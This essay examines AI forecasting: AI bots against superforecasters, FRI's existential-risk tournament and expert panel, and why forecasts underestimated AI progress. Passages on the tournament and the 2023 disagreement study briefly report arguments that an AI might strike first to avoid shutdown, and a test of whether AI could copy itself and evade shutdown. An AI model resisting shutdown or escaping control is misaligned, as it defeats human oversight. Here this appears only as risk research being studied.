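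*AI 2027* was an odd project for Kokotajlo, who had reviewed the Good Judgment evidence. In 2019 he had called it unpromising to forecast by inventing a detailed scenario and judging how plausible it feels, because people give vivid stories too much probability. But he had also reported Tetlock's view that detailed models by people with one big idea are useful raw material for more eclectic forecasters. *AI 2027* did not rely on its story alone, since it came with separate probability estimates for several of its main steps, including some by professional forecasters.

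### AI systems catch up with the superforecasters

While people used ACE's methods to forecast AI, programmers were building AI systems to forecast other events. Many of these systems imitate good human forecasters. Metaculus runs a set of simple bots that search the news, consider the outcome if nothing changes, and describe one way the event could happen and one way it could fail to. Metaculus also tells the bots that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. Each bot forecasts five times and combines the answers.

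The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) maintains ForecastBench, a running comparison of AI forecasters with superforecasters. Half of its questions are "dataset questions", which a program generates from sources such as stock prices and economic statistics. The rest are "market questions", taken from forecasting sites including Metaculus and RAND's. In July 2026, FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

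The best entry came from the startup Cassi AI. Its system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model weigh their reasoning. It was the first named system to score better than the superforecasters' median on market questions. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the measured one 41% of the time. For the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. These results do not prove that the systems are as accurate as the superforecasters, since a noisy test can miss a real difference.

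Good Judgment Inc., which sells superforecasters' predictions, responded skeptically in *Not So Fast* (2026), which points out that the human forecasts date from July 2024, so FRI has to estimate statistically how superforecasters would have done on later questions. The superforecasters also rarely updated their forecasts and worked largely alone, without the teamwork that had helped them in ACE. FRI acknowledges that its estimate becomes less reliable with time, and it scheduled a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026.

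Good Judgment also suspected some of the systems of copying. FRI had earlier found that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, 442 scored worse than the price they were given, and none demonstrably beat it. A program that only repeated the price would therefore have looked like a good forecaster.

As a better test, the company cited a *Financial Times* experiment on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market while relying heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 rate cut, superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI had dipped below 90%. But the Brier scores of a 100% forecast and a 90% forecast differ by only 0.01 when the event happens, and the Federal Reserve makes only about eight such decisions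 a year. The objections about the old baseline and the missing teamwork are more serious.

Metaculus's own contests avoid both problems. Each season, a team of ten Pros answers new questions and can discuss them in the comments. Their forecasts stay hidden from the bots. Metaculus picks the ten best bots by their results on other questions from the same season, much as ACE found superforecasters. For yes-or-no questions, it takes the median of those bots' forecasts.

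The scoring compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

$$100 \times \ln\left(\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{Pros}}}\right)$$

where each p is the probability a team gave to the actual outcome. Zero is a tie and a negative number means that the Pros did better. The last column below translates each average into a single question on which the Pros gave 70% to the right answer. The scores are from Ben Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

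| Season | Bots' average score | Statistically significant? | Bots' probability if the Pros say 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes | 62.5% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No | 64.0% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes | 58.6% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No | 69.8% |

Good Judgment had said the Pros led "by a large margin" in all of these contests. That was a fair description of most rounds up to the middle of 2025, but not of 2026. The summer gap had a p-value of 0.935, so a gap at least that large would be very common if the teams were equally good. The p-value also implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so either side could still have a modest lead.

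Four of the ten Pros still beat every bot in the summer contest, even though 274 bots gave many chances for one to get lucky. Selecting the best forecasters mattered, as it had in ACE. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the top ten.

The Metaculus Cup, in which humans and bots compete on about fifty questions a season, gave a similar picture. According to Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), humans took the first two places in the spring and a bot from the company Preseen came third. An AI won for the first time in the summer, as Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported. Luck has a large influence on a contest of fifty questions, but by then the bots were doing well in every comparison. Robert de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, withdrew his view of a year earlier that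 language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. (He has worked with Preseen.)

These contests mostly use the kind of question that ACE used, with a clear outcome a few months away. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) thinks AI is at least as good as top human forecasters on such questions, and that researchers now need to learn how far its accuracy falls on other kinds. One of his examples is the conditional forecast, such as how a Democratic victory in the next election would change the chance of a stock market crash. Only one party will win, so nobody will see what would have happened if the other had won. Five of Carlsmith's six premises are also conditional, and an AI system that forecasts them has no more of a track record on conditional questions than the superforecasters did.

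## The Forecasting Research Institute and the test of superforecasting on AI

Tetlock and several colleagues, including Josh Rosenberg and the economist Ezra Karger, launched the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) in December 2022. FRI described early forecasting research as "a proof of concept, rather than a roadmap". It set out to work on what ACE had left open: very unlikely events, outcomes that nobody will observe for decades, if ever, and subjects too complicated for a single question.

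ACE identified good forecasters by scoring their predictions against what happened, but forecasts about 2100 can't be scored that way in time to be useful. Nine months before the launch, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock proposed a substitute called reciprocal scoring in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022). Organizers randomly split accurate forecasters into two teams, and each member predicts the other team's median forecast. If Team A's median for some disaster by 2050 is 4%, a member of Team B who guessed 5% scores much better than one who guessed 30%, and both learn their scores within days.

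In theory, the best way to predict what careful people will conclude is to think carefully about the question. But the method rewards agreement, so if both teams make the same mistake, the people who also make it get the best scores. Karger and colleagues called such scores a "silver standard" and advised wariness of them unless they demonstrably reduced noise or bias or helped to predict measurable outcomes. They also suggested exercises in simulated worlds to give forecasters practice with probabilities below 1%.

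### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Tetlock's group had already tried reciprocal scoring on a large scale. From June to October 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts answered 172 questions about threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They first forecast alone, then debated the questions in online groups of their own type, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes. Each group of superforecasters then merged with a group of experts for another debate, and in the fourth stage participants could revise their forecasts a last time. The organizers scored questions up to 2030 against actual outcomes and later ones by reciprocal scoring, and gave prizes for good written explanations.

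Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, gives the median forecasts below. A catastrophe here means more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people remain. The expert figures come from the roughly 30 experts who specialized in AI.

| AI causes, by | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: AI experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: AI experts |
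|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 about eight times as high as the superforecasters did. Doubters argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult logistically, that an AI would gain little from hunting down people in remote places, and that humans would defend themselves. Others replied that an AI could use engineered diseases, nuclear weapons or attacks on supply chains, that it might strike first to avoid being shut down, and that it would only need to succeed once.

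Four months of discussion did not materially move either side, despite incentives to share their best arguments, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Part of the disagreement was about timing. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of human extinction by 2200, assuming that AGI would exist by 2070. The medians were 3% for superforecasters and 7% for experts, a much smaller ratio.

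The two groups also mostly agreed about where to direct resources, despite an eightfold difference in their estimates of extinction risk. When FRI asked them how to divide extra money or researchers among the risks, both gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters put nuclear war first only when asked to imagine dividing $50 billion in a world with no existing spending on these risks.

In both groups, people with better reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of the AI experts, which was only five people, gave a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100. Superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers. As Hadshar points out, superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. Reciprocal scoring may partly have measured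 how well people in this trial knew their peers.

The results also depend on which superforecasters take part. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023), by a member of the forecasting team Samotsvety, notes that the team expected more dramatic change from AI than the superforecasters in FRI's tournament did, much as it had differed from those who reviewed Carlsmith's report.

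### Why the two sides disagreed

In April and May 2023, FRI brought together 11 people who were skeptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by other effective altruists. The participants spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls.

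The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the resulting report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, gives the two groups' median forecasts of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, which here included a permanent collapse of civilization. The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The skeptics had little to do with that drop. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three cited the attention that AI risk had begun to receive from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

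Lack of effort does not explain the deadlock. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and each group could summarize the other's arguments well. (Their forecasts are not typical of superforecasters or experts, because FRI chose people who disagreed strongly.)

FRI then looked for "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's minds about the risk. The two possible answers to a good crux lead to very different estimates. In one of FRI's examples, someone who puts the risk at 25% gives a certain event a 20% chance of happening. They would lower their estimate to 6.2% if it happened and raise it to 29.7% if it did not. These figures are consistent, since 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

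One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. On average, the answer would narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Progress in many AI abilities and AI's near-term economic effects were weaker cruxes. So even if the two sides learned by 2030 who had been right about AI progress, they could still disagree about the danger.

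Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outdo humans at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the skeptics' median date was 2450. The groups gave similar chances, 30% for the skeptics and 40% for the concerned group, that AI would cause extinction, a collapse in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years.

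FRI traced much of this disagreement to different starting points. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theories with many steps, though they said demonstrations of dangerous abilities would shift their views. The concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report had a similar pattern of beliefs, accepting that powerful AI was likely but doubting the later steps to catastrophe. Some skeptics also disliked being cast as unworried, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

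### Scoring the tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
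| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The experts' forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters', but still poor. On the Olympiad question, the experts' forecast of 8.6% has a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters' 2.3% a score of 0.95, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50% (lower is better).

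Both groups made the opposite error on climate technology, where they overestimated progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, and the experts were again further off. The experts had expected more technical change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

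Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters could not beat a formula that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. As in ACE, the biggest gain came from combining forecasts. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to slightly beat the no-change formula but not the trend formula.

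FRI had hoped to use these scores to judge whose long-run forecasts to trust, but it found almost no correlation between people's short-run accuracy and their estimates of any long-run risk. The scores are therefore no reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction to the experts' 3%, or the reverse.

That is weaker than showing that short-run skill is useless for long-run questions. Scores on 38 questions contain a lot of luck, and luck hides correlations. If the long-run estimates are measured without error, the relationship is roughly

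$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

where r is a correlation and reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting skill. If reliability were 0.25 (an invented figure), a true correlation of 0.4 would show up as only 0.2. More than half of the participants were also superforecasters, chosen because they were already accurate, and a study of people with similar skill will have trouble detecting what skill does.

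Even a strong correlation between short-run accuracy and long-run risk forecasts would not have shown which risk forecasts were right. FRI can compare people's short-run accuracy with their beliefs about 2100, but it cannot check whether those beliefs are true. If the best short-run forecasters had all given low risks, that would have reassured only someone who already assumed that their skill carried over to long-run questions.

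The experts' greater accuracy on AI benchmarks is weak evidence that they are right about extinction. It rests on four related questions, and the 2023 project suggests that AI progress has little to do with why people disagree about the risk. More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

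### A standing panel

The tournament was run once, and its participants stopped updating their forecasts a month before ChatGPT came out. In June 2025, FRI started a monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy. About 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% in a year of ACE, so LEAP tests some of ACE's best forecasters on AI.

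In the first three surveys, experts and superforecasters mostly agreed. Where they disagreed, the experts tended to expect more progress. Forecasts varied little between kinds of expert.

When no statistic can measure an outcome, FRI asks panelists to predict how the panel will vote on it. The average expert expected 23% of panelists to say in 2030 that the world most resembled a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. Murphy and colleagues first presented this as a 23% chance of that scenario. Readers objected that a vote share is not a probability, since someone almost certain that progress will be moderate may still expect a quarter of the panel to disagree. FRI then corrected the wording.

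The panel's definition of AGI also relies on a vote. It requires a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals on nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mostly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. In the spring of 2026, the median expert and the median superforecaster each gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

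Those years apply only if AGI happens, and leave out the 20% chance that it does not. Multiplying 80% by 50% gives the superforecasters' overall chance of AGI by 2047, roughly 40%. In the Carlsmith review three years earlier, a different group of superforecasters, using a different definition, had given a 40% chance by 2070. The comparison is rough, but it suggests a large shift.

Superforecasters had also raised their estimates of AI's impact more than experts had. FRI uses a ten-point scale of technological impact devised by the election forecaster Nate Silver, on which a "technology of the century" such as electricity is an 8. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the expected level for 2040 rose from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters and from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times.

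### Forecasts against results

In less than a year, AI reached some of the performance levels that LEAP had forecast for 2030. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 33% of the hardest problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. The problem set was small, so 33% meant solving only five problems.

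In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared a range of AI forecasts, including his own as a LEAP panelist, with what had happened by October 2026. The table combines his figures with FRI's. The "time horizon" is the length of software task that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert.

| Question | Forecast | Result so far |
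|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard math problems, by 2030 | Experts: 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Time horizon by the end of 2026 | Experts: 3.4 hours; superforecasters: 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue rate by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help by the end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |

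Forecasters have sometimes been close. In a survey about AI progress by the end of 2025, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The other medians were also close or moderately low, except on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the median was 20 points too low. Todd adds that most forecasters were right not to expect large effects on economic growth or employment by now.

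The biggest surprise was in mathematics. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute listed in 2000. In September 2026, OpenAI's AI agents solved a second, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, with a computer-checked proof. A year earlier, LEAP's median expert had given a 60% chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040, and a quarter of the experts had put the chance below 30%.

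The AI researchers AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024 were much further off. Among the more than 1,000 who answered, the median date for AI solving an unsolved problem of this kind was about 2054. On Metaculus, the median of 14 forecasters was December 2033, for a stricter question that required the AI to work independently and the proof to be published in a peer-reviewed journal. Shorter-range forecasts were no more accurate. In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI superforecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year.

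### Why the forecasts were too slow

One likely cause is the habit of starting from base rates, which ACE taught and which serves forecasters well elsewhere. Most things change slowly, which is why the no-change formula did so well on the tournament's 38 questions, but AI abilities have not. The formula that extended current trends also did well, so the outside view itself did not fail, though forecasters may have picked the wrong version of it. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that the people with the best records on AI capabilities earned them by taking steady exponential trends seriously "even if they sound sci-fi".

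Todd's account of his own errors shows how hard that is. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could be sure whether the faster trend would last, so he often split the difference between the old trend and the new one. He also misread scores on new benchmarks. He tended to treat an early rise from 2% to 4% as a gain of two points, when it is a doubling and corresponds to a later rise from 10% to 20%. He says his forecasts improved once he corrected both mistakes.

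He also put the chance of a Millennium solution by the end of 2027 at 7% partly because he had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. Some LEAP panelists with low forecasts similarly wrote that AI could apply known techniques but not produce the deep new concepts such problems need.

Superforecasters' limited knowledge of AI may explain their errors in the 2022 tournament, where experts were less wrong on all four AI results. Later evidence fits that explanation less well. By the spring of 2026, LEAP's superforecasters expected AGI slightly sooner than the experts did, and expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks by 2028 rather than 2030. Specialists also produced the 2054 estimate, though specialists' forecasts have not always been too slow. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged that AI Impacts' 2016 survey had on the whole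 got the pace of progress "just right".

Alexander reports that some experts think there is nothing to explain, and there is a reasonable case for their view. Events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, and a 60% chance by 2040, spread evenly over the years, is only about 6% a year. Both forecasts could therefore have been sensible even if a Millennium Prize Problem is solved in 2026. AI results also depend on the same underlying progress, so a dozen misses may all stem from one surprise.

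By the superforecasters' estimates, the chance that all four AI results in the 2022 tournament would occur was at most 2.3%, the probability they gave the least likely one, however closely the results were linked. For experts the limit was 8.6%. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' figure would have been about 3 in 100,000. A 2.3% event can happen by bad luck, but forecasters underestimated AI again in 2025 and 2026, when they could already see the earlier errors. Open Philanthropy's earlier analysis of the Metaculus tournament had found the same bias on benchmarks. A good method should learn from repeated errors in one direction, so luck explains any single miss better than it explains the whole series.

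Forecasters with the opposite reputation did better, though not perfectly. Todd calls *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts, with events moving 70–90% as fast as in its scenario. But the scenario put the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, also found in early 2026 that AI coding was advancing faster than it had expected.

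Nardo doubts that this kind of skill will be enough from now on. The same forecasters have done worse on politics, geopolitics and culture, which have no smooth trend lines to follow and increasingly determine how AI develops. LEAP has begun to collect forecasts on these subjects. In LEAP's ninth survey, FRI asked about democratic backsliding, losses from cybercrime, and when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model.
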